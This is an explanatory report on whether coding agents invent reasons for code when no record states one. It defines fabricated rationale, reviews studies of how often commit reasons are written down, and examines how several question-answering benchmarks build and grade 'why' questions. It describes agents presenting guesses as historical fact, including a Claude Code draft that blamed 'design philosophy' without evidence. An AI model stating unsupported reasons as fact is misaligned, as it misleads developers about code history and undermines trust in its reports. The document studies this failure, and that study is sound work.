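# Do coding agents invent reasons for code when no reason was recorded?

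## Questions about why code was written, and what counts as inventing a reason

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools for searching, reading and changing a codebase. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is one example. Developers use agents to write code and to learn about code that other people wrote. In its documentation, Anthropic advises newcomers to a project to ask Claude Code whatever they would ask a senior engineer, and gives the example of asking why a certain line calls one function instead of another.

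A question about why code was written may concern a decision that somebody made years earlier. If that person wrote the reason down, the agent may be able to find it. Often nobody did, and the agent can then report that it found no reason, offer a guess labeled as one, or state an invented reason as fact. An invented reason is hard to spot because it looks just like a real one.

The usual name for the missing information is design rationale: the reason the authors of some code actually had for writing it that way.

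### Where developers keep code and reasons

A repository is a project's folder together with the revision history of every file in it. Developers change a repository through commits, which the glossary of GitHub, a website that hosts repositories, defines as individual changes to a file or set of files. The version-control program Git saves each commit along with who made it and when. A commit usually carries a commit message, a short description of the change. Git's "blame" feature shows which commit last modified each line of a file, so a developer or an agent can find that commit in one step. If the commit only re-indented the line, they have to search further back.

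Developers tend to discuss a change outside the commit. An issue is a suggested improvement, task or question about the repository, with its own discussion thread. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's collaborators discuss and then accept or reject. A code comment is a note inside the code file that the computer ignores. Google's *Documentation Best Practices* reserves comments within the code for information that the code cannot contain, "such as why the code is there". A design document discusses a proposed implementation at length, and Google recommends keeping it afterwards as an archive of decisions. Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011) proposes a shorter document of one or two pages for each decision, with sections on the forces that influenced it and on its consequences.

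Any of these texts counts as a record if it states the reason for the code. Many don't, and a commit message can describe a change accurately without explaining why it was made. People who need the reason therefore move from one text to the next. In *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), a study of how developers at one company check each other's changes, many participants opened the original issue to find out what a change was for. One of them said that people differ in how much they want to write in a commit message. Programmers also need records of their own work. A chapter on documentation from Google gives the hypothetical example of a programmer who looks at their own two-year-old code and wonders why they wrote it that way.

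### Three meanings of "why is this code here?"

Researchers have often defined the rationale of a commit informally, as the answer to "why was this code implemented this way?" Al Safwan and Servant (2019), in *Decomposing the Rationale of Code Commits*, point out that developers can interpret this question in different ways, each needing a different answer. They interviewed 20 developers and identified 15 components of rationale. These include the goal (what the author wanted to achieve), the need (why the author had to achieve it), and the "selected alternative" (why the author made these changes and not others).

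A test of coding agents can start with a coarser division than fifteen components. Someone who asks "why is this code here?" may want to know what the code does for the program, what purpose it serves, or what reason its author had.

An invented example shows the difference. A program (the client) sends requests to a remote server and tries again when a request fails. It waits one second before the first retry and doubles the wait each time. One of its files contains this line:

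`MAX_RETRIES = 7`

The line has no comment. Blame leads to a commit with the message "update client". No issue or pull request is attached to the commit, and the project has no design document that mentions retries.

Suppose a developer asks why the client gives up after repeated failures. The full answer is in the code, where a loop counts the retries and stops when the count reaches the constant. Anyone can check this by running the client against a server that always fails.

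The question of why there is a limit at all is about purpose, and the code plus some general engineering knowledge gives a good answer: without a limit, the client would keep calling a dead server forever. Purpose is sometimes harder to infer from code. Brooker (2020), in *Code Only Says What it Does*, gives the example of values stored in an ArrayList, a type of list that keeps its items in order and gives fast access to any position. The code looks the same whether the program depends on the order, depends on the fast access, or uses an ArrayList because the author found it easiest to write.

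Only the question of why the number is seven, when five or ten would run just as well, is about history, and it can rarely be answered from the code. Seven could have come from a careful measurement, a supplier's instructions, a snippet copied from another project or a guess. *Git Knows Who. AI Knows What. Nobody Knows Why*, a personal blog post by Pandey, gives a similar example of a line that ignores any distance under 50. The line might filter out GPS noise, prevent duplicate events or patch over a past production incident, and nothing in it favours one of these reasons over the others. Code does sometimes record much of its history, as when a constant is named after a bug report.

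The wording of a "why" question often doesn't show whether it is about what the code requires or what its author was thinking. "Why does this code call `foo()` instead of `bar()`?" can be answered from the code if `bar()` cannot accept the data being passed. If both functions would work and the author distrusted one of them, the answer depends on the author's thinking at the time. An earlier guide to the same tool, Anthropic's *Claude Code*, lists "Why was this API designed this way?" among the questions to answer by searching the Git history (an API is the set of functions that a program offers to other software). The guide says it helps to tell the agent explicitly to look there. It gives "why does ExecutionFactory have such a weird api?" as an example of a poor prompt, and recommends instead asking the agent to go through the history and summarize how the API came about. This advice suggests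 that the agent did not reliably check the history unprompted.

### Four answers to "why seven?"

The table gives four short answers, all made up for illustration. Three of them fit the example as described. The other cites a record that the original example doesn't include, so for that row only, the commit belongs to pull request 212, whose description reads: "Switching to the backup server can take up to two minutes, so keep retrying for that long."

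| Type of answer | Example | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cited record | "According to pull request 212, switching to the backup server can take two minutes. Seven retries cover that." | A record that the agent opened contains the reason |
| Labelled inference | "I found no stated reason. The seven waits add up to 127 seconds, so my guess is that the author wanted about two minutes of cover." | Arithmetic on the code, clearly presented as a guess |
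| Abstention | "I checked the code, the commit history, the issues and the pull requests, and none of them gives a reason for seven." | A search that found nothing |
| Fabricated rationale | "The team chose seven after an outage in which the client gave up too early." | Nothing: no record mentions an outage |

A fabricated rationale is a reason stated as historical fact without support in any record the agent had. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. A labelled inference is a possible reason that the answer clearly presents as a guess from the code. For example, "an outage might explain it" is a labelled inference, while "an outage led to it", without support in the records, is a fabricated rationale. In an abstention, the agent says that the records do not give the reason or that it cannot determine the reason. Whether a labelled inference should earn as much credit as an abstention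 is a question about scoring.

A citation supports an answer only if the cited text exists and contains the reason. In the original example, an agent would be fabricating if it cited pull request 212, which does not exist, or if it cited the real message "update client" as evidence of an outage.

Suppose someone calls the person who wrote the line, who remembers that there really was an outage. The agent's fabricated answer is then true, but it was still unsupported, because the agent had no evidence of the outage and could just as well have produced the same sentence if the outage had never happened. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that account for people's choices, though not for choices about code. It credits a model with generating a rationale if the account is coherent and plausible, but with explaining the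 decision only if evidence connects the account to what actually shaped the decision.

This makes fabrication easier to measure, because a tester only has to know which records the agent had and what they contain. The tester does not have to discover the true reason, which may be lost for good. The drawback is that a supported answer can still be false. An author may write a tidy reason in a pull request but have had another one in mind, and an agent may then repeat the tidy reason with a citation.

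Misstating what the code does is a separate error from inventing a reason for it. With the retry limit at seven, the client sends at most eight requests, the original and seven retries. A short test will show that an agent is wrong if it puts the total at seven, but no test of the program will show whether an outage led someone to choose that limit. One answer can contain both errors, and a careful count records them separately.

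### What a developer risks by believing an invented reason

According to Cognitect, a newcomer who does not know why a decision was made can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. If a team accepts too many decisions this way, it becomes afraid to change anything. Blind changes may damage the project without anyone noticing, for instance by dropping support for a requirement that no test covers.

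An invented reason leads to the same two mistakes, but the developer no longer realizes that they don't know the real reason. A developer who believes the outage story may keep seven retries long after the server that needed them has gone. Or suppose the real, unrecorded reason was that switching to a backup takes two minutes, but the agent states that the author simply copied a default value. The developer lowers the limit to three retries, which cover seven seconds of waiting, and the client fails the next time the server switches over.

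A confident answer also tends to end the search. Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant, in *Developers’ Need for the Rationale of Code Commits* (2022), found that most of their participants needed the rationale of a commit several times a week or more, and that a hard search could take over 30 minutes. Developers sometimes gave up, and staff changes on the project were one cause. A developer can still ask a colleague if the agent abstains in the first minute, but has little reason to after getting a convincing story.

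### Kinds of question, and the terms used in marking

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, describes an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and then applies grading logic to the output. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tests on which people can compare different systems. For "why" questions about code, its items fall into three types:

- A recorded item is a why-question whose answer is in a record the agent can reach. "Why seven?" is a recorded item if pull request 212 exists.
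- An unrecorded item is a why-question for which a defined search of the available records found no stated reason. "Why seven?" is an unrecorded item in the original example.
- A code-derivable item is a why-question that the agent can answer from what the code does, without knowing its history. "Why does the client stop after eight requests?" belongs here.

A "defined search" matters because a reason missing from one source may be recorded in another. Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, describe a real commit to OkHttp, a library that Java programs use to send web requests. The commit removed code for ALPN, an extension that lets a client tell a server which protocols it supports. The commit message, "Dropping ALPN support", gives the goal but not the reason. A tester who searched only commit messages would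 wrongly classify the reason as unrecorded. A comment in the changed file mentions a concurrency bug in Android 4.4, and two issues link a crash to a call that is unsafe when several parts of a program make it at once. One of those issues also includes the workarounds the developers considered.

Whether a reason counts as recorded also depends on what the agent can access. Anthropic recommends installing GitHub's command-line tool so that its agent can work with issues and pull requests. If an agent can't access the issue tracker, a question whose reason appears only in an issue no longer counts as one with a recorded reason.

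Records can also be partial. If pull request 212 read only "retry so that short network failures don't lose orders", it would explain why the client retries but not why the number is seven. "Why does the client retry?" would then be a recorded item, and "why seven?" would be an unrecorded item about the same line of code.

Marking the answers takes more judgement than marking code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, gives the agent real GitHub issues to fix and then runs the project's tests. A prose explanation can't be run, so a benchmark can supply a reference answer, which is assumed to be correct, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a good answer has to meet. The marker may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that marks answers. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* distinguishes judges that score one answer at a time from judges that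 pick the better of two. Counting fabrications calls for scoring one at a time, because both answers in a pair may be invented.

The fabrication rate is the share of unrecorded items on which an agent gives a fabricated rationale. With 40 such items and 10 fabricated rationales, the rate is 25%. An agent that abstained on every question would score 0% but be useless, so the rate means little without the same agent's results on recorded items, where it should find the reason.

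## How often the reason for a code change is recorded, and where

The fabrication rate matters more in practice if people often ask for reasons that nobody wrote down. The closest evidence comes from researchers who searched the texts surrounding real commits for a stated reason. Their results depend heavily on what they counted as a reason.

### The fifteen components of a rationale

Al Safwan and colleagues split the reason for a code change into 15 components, which are one way to count how much of it is recorded. They took nine components from earlier literature, added 18 from interviews with developers, and merged the ones that overlapped.

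Sun and colleagues later looked for nine of the 15 components in texts linked to 63 commits. They skipped five that are mostly available from Git's data, and Benefits, which their annotators could not reliably tell apart from Need. The last column of the table shows how many commits they found each component for.

| Component | Question it answers | Commits with a written answer, of 63 |
|---|---|---|
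| Goal | What did the developer want to achieve? | 61 |
| Need | Why did they have to achieve it? | 34 |
| Benefits | What is gained by achieving it? | not counted |
| Constraints | What limited the developer's choices? | 0 |
| Alternatives | What else could they have done? | 9 |
| Selected alternative | Why these changes and not others? | 4 |
| Dependency | Which other changes does this one rely on? | 0 |
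| Committer | Who changed the code? | not counted |
| Time | Why did they change it then? | not counted |
| Location | Which files or other items changed? | not counted |
| Modifications | What exactly changed in them? | not counted |
| Explanation of modifications | What are the details of the implementation? | not counted |
| Validation | How do the changes achieve the goal? | 2 |
| Maturity stage | How finished is this code? | 1 |
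| Side effects | What else does the change affect? | 2 |

A commit to Retrofit, a Java library for web requests, shows the difference between the first two rows. Its goal was to add a version of a function that accepts any status code, the number a web server sends to report how a request went. The need was that tests could not check successful responses other than the standard "200 OK". Alternatives are solutions developers discussed but did not implement.

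The annotators' definition of Goal also included plain descriptions of the change, so a written goal may add little to what a reader can learn from the code. The question about the retry limit, "Why seven?", is about the selected alternative.

### What the annotators found in 63 commits

Sun and colleagues started from 1,649 commits that another team had selected by hand from five open-source Java projects. After dropping commits that changed no Java files, bundled unrelated changes or were unusually large, they drew 63 of the remaining 830 at random, 12 or 13 per project. For each one, they collected the commit message, the comments in the changed code, and any issues, pull requests and reviewers' remarks on GitHub that they could link to it. They discarded 48 of the resulting 339 texts because those were mainly about other changes, which left 291 texts with 2,602 sentences.

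Two annotators read the code and the texts, then independently marked each sentence with the components it expressed, if any. After each of six rounds, they settled their disagreements and refined a written rulebook. The work took about 83 hours, or almost 80 minutes per commit, including writing short reference summaries of each rationale. Labeling a large test set this way would take a lot of time.

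The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of sentences on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. Suppose each marks 20% of sentences as containing a reason. By chance they would both mark 4% and both leave 64% unmarked, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then 0.59 if they agree on 87% of sentences and 0.78 if they agree on 93%. In the study, kappa for the components rose from 0.58 to 0.79 over the rounds. Even at the end, two careful annotators with the code, the full discussion and a rulebook sometimes disagreed about whether a sentence stated a reason. Some reasons were only implied, and others ran across several sentences.

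The annotators found no stated need for 29 of the 63 commits (46%). Each project had six or seven commits with a stated need. The annotators found nothing about the selected alternative in 59 commits. That figure probably overstates the problem, because some changes, such as correcting a misspelled name, have no alternative worth discussing. The annotators also defined Need to include reasons for implementing a change in a particular way, so they may have counted some answers to "why this and not that?" as needs.

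Al Safwan and colleagues' participants gave a more positive account, reporting that they found the rationale of a commit often or almost always. But the components of rationale they needed most included the modifications, location, committer and time, which Git mostly supplies. They also said they recorded alternatives, selected alternatives, constraints and maturity stage least often, which fits the low counts in the table. Asking the author does not always help either. One participant looked into a puzzling decision and found that they had made it themselves.

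### What an agent misses if it reads only the code

Of the 34 commits for which the need for the change was written down, 10 had it in the commit message. The other 24 had it only elsewhere, mostly in issues and pull requests. A tester who searched only commit messages would therefore classify the need as unrecorded for 53 commits, rather than the 29 for which the wider search did not find it.

Source files contained even less rationale. Of the 86 sentences that stated a need, 39 were in issues, 28 in pull requests, 14 in commit messages and only five in code comments of any kind. An agent limited to source files would miss the other 81, along with every sentence about alternatives. An agent with access to the issues would still need to read them closely, because only about a fifth of the sentences expressed rationale, even in issues that contained some.

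In the case of the OkHttp commit that dropped ALPN support, for example, an agent could reasonably and correctly guess from the comment in the changed file, `Platform.java`, that the Android bug led to the removal. But it couldn't learn from the comment what the bug did to people's apps, or why the maintainers removed the feature instead of working around the bug. The crash appears only in the issues, as do the workarounds, which were meant to last until a fixed version of Android became widely available. An agent that presented either as what happened, without access to the issues, would be making it up.

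### How far the 63 commits generalize

The share of commits with a written need, 54%, may be too high for code in general. Sun and colleagues chose their filters partly to focus on commits likely to have a rationale, and all five projects are large and widely used. The share could also be too low, because they left out chat and mailing lists, which were not consistently available across the projects. Apache Dubbo, for example, has a public mailing-list archive, and some of the missing reasons may be there. With a sample of 63, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The commits date from 2021 or earlier, so they show little about how developers record reasons now that coding agents are common.

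Another limitation is that the study sampled commits at random, while developers probably ask about lines that look odd, and several commits may have shaped one line. An odd line might be more likely than average to have an explanation, because its author expected the question, or less likely, because a good explanation would have made the question unnecessary. The study is good evidence that missing reasons are common in well-run projects, but it does not show how often the reason is unrecorded when developers ask agents about code.

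### A project that nearly always gives reasons

By contrast, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) found that 98.9% of the commits they studied in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, gave some reason in the commit message. For *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, they labeled 2,234 sentences from 366 commits to one component, the Out-of-Memory Killer, which shuts down a running program when the computer runs out of memory. In a typical example, a developer gives the component its own limit on how many log entries it may print, and explains that it should not have to share a limit with another part of the kernel that is flooding the log.

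Project culture is a likely cause. Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors should explain the motivation for a change. Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2025) report in *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source Software* that kernel commit messages are usually five to ten sentences long.

But the 98.9% and 54% figures measure different things. The researchers chose this component as a best case because they expected it to have good explanations. They also labeled generously. They counted a bare "fix" or "cleanup" as a reason because it implies that something was wrong, and they also counted the complete sentence "Unify it." When the three annotators could not agree on a sentence, it received every label any of them had given it. Sun and colleagues' annotators would probably have marked many of these short phrases as goals, and goals were nearly universal in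 their sample too. The kernel messages may still be much better than average, but comparing the two percentages doesn't show by how much.

### What commit messages omit or misstate

Tian and colleagues, whose commits Sun and colleagues later sampled, found in 2022 that many commit messages lacked essential information. *ComBeautify* (2026) reports their figure as 44%. Two more studies from 2026 cover instructions written for AI agents rather than ordinary program code.

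*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) examined 496 pull requests and stand-alone commits in which developers edited the built-in instructions and tool descriptions that four open-source coding agents send to their models. Developers gave some reason in 90% of them, but explained the edit itself in only 48%. In the other 42%, they explained only the larger code change that the edit came with, such as a new feature. They gave no reason in 38% of the stand-alone commits, compared with 7% of the pull requests.

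Messages can also be wrong about what changed. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared 277 sets of commit messages with the edits developers made when adapting "skills", which are reusable packages of instructions for agents. On average, the messages covered 63.4% of the kinds of change the developers made, and 59.8% of the kinds of change described in the messages had no match in the edits. The developers may not be responsible for all of the mismatch, because a language model labeled the messages without seeing the edits, with two people checking its work, and a message may describe something that a later commit undid. The messages gave an objective in 76.2% of cases and an outside requirement in only 21.7%, which resembles the gap between Goal and Need in the Java projects.

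### When agents write the records

Coding agents now write many commit messages, and these messages are long. *Agent or Human?* (2026) reports that the typical Claude Code message is 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same repositories. The extra length doesn't show whether the messages give reasons for the changes, and *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes the quality of agents' messages as largely unexplored.

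Many tools write the commit message from the diff, the line-by-line comparison of the code before and after a change. For a diff that raises the retry limit, the message "Increase maximum retries from 5 to 7" is accurate but only repeats the diff. A model cannot extract a reason that the diff does not contain.

The tool needs another source for the reason. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) gives an example from Ignite, an open-source data platform. A developer added a setting that lets Ignite work out a missing key from the rest of an incoming message. One generator described the setting correctly but did not explain the problem it solved. Another, TraceMsg, which uses the issue linked to a commit, explained that missing keys had been causing failures. This helps the next reader, although the reason was already recorded in the issue. An agent can add a new reason to the record only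 if someone gives it one, for example if a developer types "the backup server takes two minutes, so raise the limit" and the agent copies that into the commit message.

Without a recorded reason to draw on, the model may still give one, as in "Increase maximum retries from 5 to 7 to survive longer outages." Common ways of grading these tools may not catch an invented reason. In *CAMGen* (2026), for example, evaluators rated messages on whether they gave a coherent rationale consistent with the code change. The message about outages would pass that test even if outages were not the reason for the change.

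Once the agent saves the message, the guess becomes part of the project's history. Suppose someone asks a second agent "why seven?" a year later. It finds the commit, reads about outages and answers with a citation. This answer doesn't meet the definition of a fabricated rationale, because the record the second agent opened does contain the reason. A test that checks only this answer will count it as supported and miss the first agent's invention. A guess saved in a code comment can cause the same problem and is even easier to find, because it sits next to the line. This example is hypothetical, but agents do rely on saved text. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (2026) had Claude Code search for the commits that had introduced known bugs. With all commit messages deleted from the repositories, the agent could still do the task but ran a third more commands.

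How much agents comment their code depends partly on their vendors' instructions. Paixão and colleagues found that Claude Code's instructions on writing comments changed five times. For many consecutive releases, they told the agent to add no comments unless the user asked, while more recent releases tell it to match the amount of commenting already in the code. An agent's working notes, such as plans, could be a better source because they date from when it made its choices, but developers rarely keep them. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found saved plans in only ten of 36,710 repositories.

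### The Lore proposal

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes to store the missing reasons in the commit message itself. Lore uses Git trailers, which are labeled lines at the end of a message that software can search. The first line of the message gives the reason for the change, and the trailers add what the diff cannot show. They include `Constraint` for outside limits on the decision, `Rejected` for alternatives and why the author dismissed them, `Confidence`, `Not-tested`, and `Directive` for warnings to whoever edits the code next. A Lore message for the retry limit might look like this:

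```
Keep retrying until the backup server has taken over

Constraint: Switching to the backup can take two minutes
Rejected: Five retries | covers only 31 seconds
Confidence: high
Not-tested: Switching under heavy load
```

This would let a reader answer "why seven?" in one step. The first two trailers also correspond to components that Sun and colleagues rarely or never found. They found alternatives for nine commits and constraints for none.

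Nobody has reported a test of Lore. Stetsenko suggests a six-month test in which two teams work on the same project, one with Lore and the other with ordinary messages. The test would compare how often agents complete their tasks and how often they propose a previously rejected approach, among other measures. None of the suggested measures would show whether the recorded reasons are true.

That is a serious gap because Stetsenko expects agents to fill in the trailers, reasoning that they already have the context of the decision. They do if the developer explained the decision or the agent weighed the options itself. If the developer only typed "set retries to seven", the agent has no rejected alternative to report, and an empty `Rejected` line may lead it to make one up. Every trailer is optional, so the agent can leave the line out instead. Stetsenko concedes that people may approve poor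 entries without reading them properly, and that Lore makes trust easier to audit but doesn't solve the problem of trust.

In a simpler format, Conventional Commits, developers begin each message with a label such as "fix". *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (2026) found that security-related messages in this format were less informative than others. Lore may do better because it requires far more than a label, but it can only help with future commits.

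## How current benchmarks write and mark their "why" questions

Several benchmarks already test whether AI systems can explain why code is the way it is. Sun and colleagues found that almost half of the commits in their sample had no written statement of why the change was needed, so a benchmark built from ordinary projects should contain many "why" questions that nobody can answer from the records. But in four recent sets of questions about whole repositories, every question has a reference answer that gives an explanation. The meaning of a high score depends on where those explanations came from.

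### Questions and answers that a model drafts

*SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) started with 77,100 GitHub issues from 12 popular Python projects. It kept the 41,955 with at least 1,000 characters and used a language model to extract 127,415 questions about understanding the code. Two annotators sorted 1,000 of these questions by hand into four types ("what", "why", "where" and "how"), each with three narrower intentions, and GPT-5 sorted the rest. "Why" questions made up 23.1% of the total, or about 29,000. Their three intentions are design rationale, purpose and performance.

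Developers may ask "why" even more often than that. The prompt limited the model to extracting questions that code, logic or documentation can answer, so the model could have excluded a question like "why seven?" at this first step.

The benchmark's questions come from templates based on common developer questions. A model filled in the templates with classes and functions from 15 projects and was told to make each question as difficult as possible. People then screened and refined the results, leaving 720 questions, with equal numbers of each type.

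Some of the published examples give away part of the answer. One asks why the validation logic in a function called `guess_filename` prevents security vulnerabilities. The question presupposes that the check is for security, so an agent only needs to describe how it helps. If the programmer added the check for another reason, such as tidier file names, the question wouldn't prompt the agent to find that out. Another example asks why a method delays a step until the program needs the result, "rather than visiting frames upfront". Many programmers could give a sensible answer without seeing the code, because delaying work is a standard way to avoid work that turns out to be unnecessary.

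For each question, the researchers retrieved relevant code and documentation, and a language model drafted a reference answer from this material with help from four experienced developers. Two experts then checked each answer, and a third joined them if they disagreed significantly. The corrections averaged about 42 words per answer, and the answers average 267 words, so most of the wording is probably still the model's.

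The researchers discarded any question whose answer they could not ground sufficiently in the repository's code and documentation. That rule is reasonable for a benchmark that needs checkable answers, but it leaves only two possible outcomes for a question about a reason nobody recorded. If the reviewers notice that the reason was never written down, they discard the question. If the model has inferred a sensible reason from the code and the reviewers accept the code as sufficient grounding, the question stays. Its reference answer is then a reconstruction, meaning a reason worked out from the code instead of found in a record.

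An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scores each agent's answer on correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and coherence, each worth up to 20 points. The judge receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer, but not the repository. Its instructions are to compare the two answers point by point and deduct points for any deviation or omission.

These rules could reward a fabricated rationale. Suppose the reference answer to "why seven?" is a guess that the author wanted about two minutes of cover. An agent that states the same guess as fact would get high marks. An agent that abstains would lose most of its marks for completeness. An agent that finds a different, real reason in an old issue and reports it accurately would lose marks for correctness.

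In the main test, Peng and colleagues ran six models in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Questions about design rationale averaged 71.48 out of 100, the highest of the 12 intentions, while "what" questions averaged 65.81. The researchers suggest that models do well when comments or architectural notes state the information. If so, many of the questions ask about reasons that someone wrote down, and the scores partly measure how well agents find and repeat them. They did not test this explanation by removing the comments.

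Another part of the score has little to do with the repository. Across all four question types, GPT-5.1 scored 61.41 when it received only the question, compared with 70.79 in OpenHands. More than half of the 61.41 points came from relevance and clarity, which a fluent invented answer can earn as easily as a true one. Three outside engineers who marked GPT-5.1's answers by hand were even more generous, giving the answers written without the repository about 18 points out of 20 for each of these two qualities. The engineers also had the reference answers, so their marks support the LLM judge's ranking of the different set-ups but do not show that the reference answers are true.

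### Testing with and without documentation

*Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) did remove the comments. It also reversed the usual order by having a model write each answer before its question.

A passage of documentation from one of ten Python projects is used only to set the topic. Claude Opus 4.6 then explores the code and writes an answer that has to go beyond the passage. For "why" questions, it is told to look for patterns that reveal design decisions, such as defensive checks, performance optimizations and fallback logic. A language model then compares the answer with the documentation and rejects it if it significantly contradicts the documentation.

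Next, a model checks each claim in the answer against a copy of the code without comments or documentation, and deletes any it cannot confirm. The prompt lists "design rationale from docstrings" among the things to delete (a docstring is a description at the start of a function, class or file). Finally, a model writes a question to fit what is left, along with a rubric of the points a good answer should cover.

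If the developers wrote down their reason, this process tends to remove it from the reference answer, while a reason that the model inferred from the code can stay. No person checked the answers. The comparison with the documentation flagged minor discrepancies in 61.6% of them, and the researchers kept those answers.

A published example comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The function `ogrinspect` joins lines of text that a second, private function produces one at a time, and the question is why the code is split this way. According to the reference answer, the split lets another command add its own text before joining the lines and check which options the private function accepts. Anyone can confirm in the code that the command does both. The benchmark classes the question as one about purpose, and the answer explains well what the split is useful for. But the code would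 look the same if the author had split the function to make it easier to test, and someone had later written the command to take advantage of the split.

Four models answered each of the 528 questions under three conditions: with no repository, with the code but no comments or documentation, and with the full repository. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, gave each answer up to five points each for accuracy, completeness and specificity, meaning whether it names particular files and functions. The score is the share of the 15 available points:

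score = (accuracy + completeness + specificity) / 15

The table shows the average scores. The last column is the difference between the first two conditions.

| Question type | No repository | Code only | Full repository | Gain from reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.484 | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.376 |
| Why | 0.536 | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.301 |
| Where | 0.479 | 0.863 | 0.874 | 0.384 |
| How | 0.500 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.369 |

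"Why" questions had the highest scores without the repository and the lowest scores with it. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the no-repository scores that models are most likely to have memorized design rationale. Reasons may instead be easier to guess than file locations. A model that has never seen a project can still suggest that the code stores results to save time, but it can hardly guess which file does this. The no-repository scores don't show whether a model remembered a reason or guessed it correctly.

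The researchers expected documentation to help most with "why" questions, because comments often contain reasons, but it raised the average by only 0.003, which is not statistically significant. They explain that the reference answers rely entirely on the code, so agents can answer without documentation. This explanation is fair, but it also means the result is weak evidence of how useful documentation is for learning reasons. An agent that found a programmer's stated reason in a docstring could earn no credit for it if the process had deleted that reason from the reference answer. The researchers themselves call the near-zero difference partly self-confirming.

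They also wrote 100 questions whose reference answers come from the documentation alone. On these, the average score was 0.629 without the repository, 0.860 with only the code and 0.931 with everything. Agents without the documentation still did surprisingly well, partly because specificity averaged about 4.9 out of 5 with only the code. Adding the documentation raised accuracy from about 4.2 to 4.6 and completeness from about 3.8 to 4.5.

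Zhang and colleagues take the high code-only score as a sign that agents can infer much of the documented information from code. That may be true, and some of the models may also have remembered the documentation, since the projects are well known. But without the documentation, a question about the developers' reasons can become an unrecorded item, and a guess stated as fact is then a fabricated rationale even if it matches the missing text. The instructions also encouraged guessing by telling agents that the documentation was missing and that they had to derive their understanding from the code alone. The researchers do not give separate scores for "why" questions in this set, or count how many answers presented a guess as fact.

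Agents could not use the commit history in any of the three conditions. They had tools to read a file, list a folder and search Python files, but none to run Git. The researchers deleted Git's folder from the code-only copy. Even where the folder remained, reading its files as plain text would be of little use, because Git compresses commits. Issues and pull requests are on GitHub, outside the copy. The "full repository" condition therefore left out the places where Sun and colleagues found most of the stated needs, although it included documentation files, which their study did not cover.

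### Removing questions that models can answer without the code

In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude questions that models can answer from general knowledge. They chose 26 less-studied Python projects and had Claude Code write questions and draft answers after exploring each repository and reading 20 of its issues on a given topic. In the prompt, they asked for questions whose answers people can check against the code, documentation or a published standard, and warned against questions of opinion.

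Three models then answered each question without the repository, and an LLM judge marked their answers against the reference answer. Because some models score higher than others overall, the researchers converted each score to a common scale:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Here, s is a model's average score on the question, μ is its average over all questions, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely its scores vary. If a model averages 26 points with a standard deviation of 4, a score of 34 gives a z of 2. The researchers averaged z over the three models and discarded questions with a high average z, which left 260 questions. Of these, 65 are "why" questions, including 24 about design rationale.

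This filter probably removes questions whose reference answer is the first reason an experienced programmer would think of, because models should match that answer without the code. It can't remove a question whose reference answer is a reconstruction that depends on details of the code, because a model without the repository won't reproduce those details.

Human annotators explored the code themselves, compared their answers with Claude Code's drafts and corrected the drafts. In one case, Claude Code presented a mechanism as a motive. The question was why the compiler for Hy, a programming language that runs on top of Python, creates redundant temporary variables for nested conditions instead of using Python's more compact `elif` chains. Claude Code's draft answer cited a fundamental architectural decision that "prioritizes semantic correctness over performance optimization".

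The annotators found that the compiler can reuse a temporary variable only for conditions that use an internal symbol, `if*`. Hy's usual command for listing several conditions, `cond`, produces ordinary `if` forms, so the compiler doesn't reuse the variable. The annotators rewrote the reference answer to give this more concrete cause and noted that the draft had "superficially blamed design philosophy".

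The draft looks like a fabricated rationale, because it claims to know what Hy's developers cared about most but cites only code. The corrected answer is better because anyone can check it, but it explains only how the compiler ends up with the extra variables, not why nobody made `cond` use `if*`. In their note, the annotators write that `cond` bypasses the optimization "inadvertently", which is also a claim about the developers' intentions that the code alone can't confirm.

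Without this correction, the benchmark would have marked other systems against the draft. An agent that gave the same design philosophy as the reason would have scored well, while one that found the real mechanism might have lost marks. The annotators caught this draft because the code contradicted its account of the compiler. An invented motive that fitted the code would have been much harder to catch.

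### Answers from developers

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the answers in *RepoProbe* from GitHub Discussions, a forum attached to a repository, instead of having a model invent them. They collected 5,233 threads in which a project's maintainers or the person asking had marked a reply as the answer. The projects all date from 2024 or later, so models are less likely to have memorized them. The final set has 500 questions from 50 projects in 15 programming languages.

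A maintainer's reply can contain a reason that isn't in the code, so this source could have supplied real answers to questions about history. Suppose someone asked "why seven?" in such a forum, and the person who wrote the line replied that the company running the server had recommended it. That reply would be excellent evidence of the real reason. But the researchers used a model to check that an agent could find the evidence for every required point in the code or in the text of the question, and discarded questions that failed. They would have discarded this one because the company's recommendation is in neither place.

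The check is fair to the agents, which had access to the repository but not to the forum. It also removes any reason known only to the developers from the reference answers, unless the question already includes it. For 225 of the 500 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also summarized linked pages and rewritten the question or answer to include the summaries.

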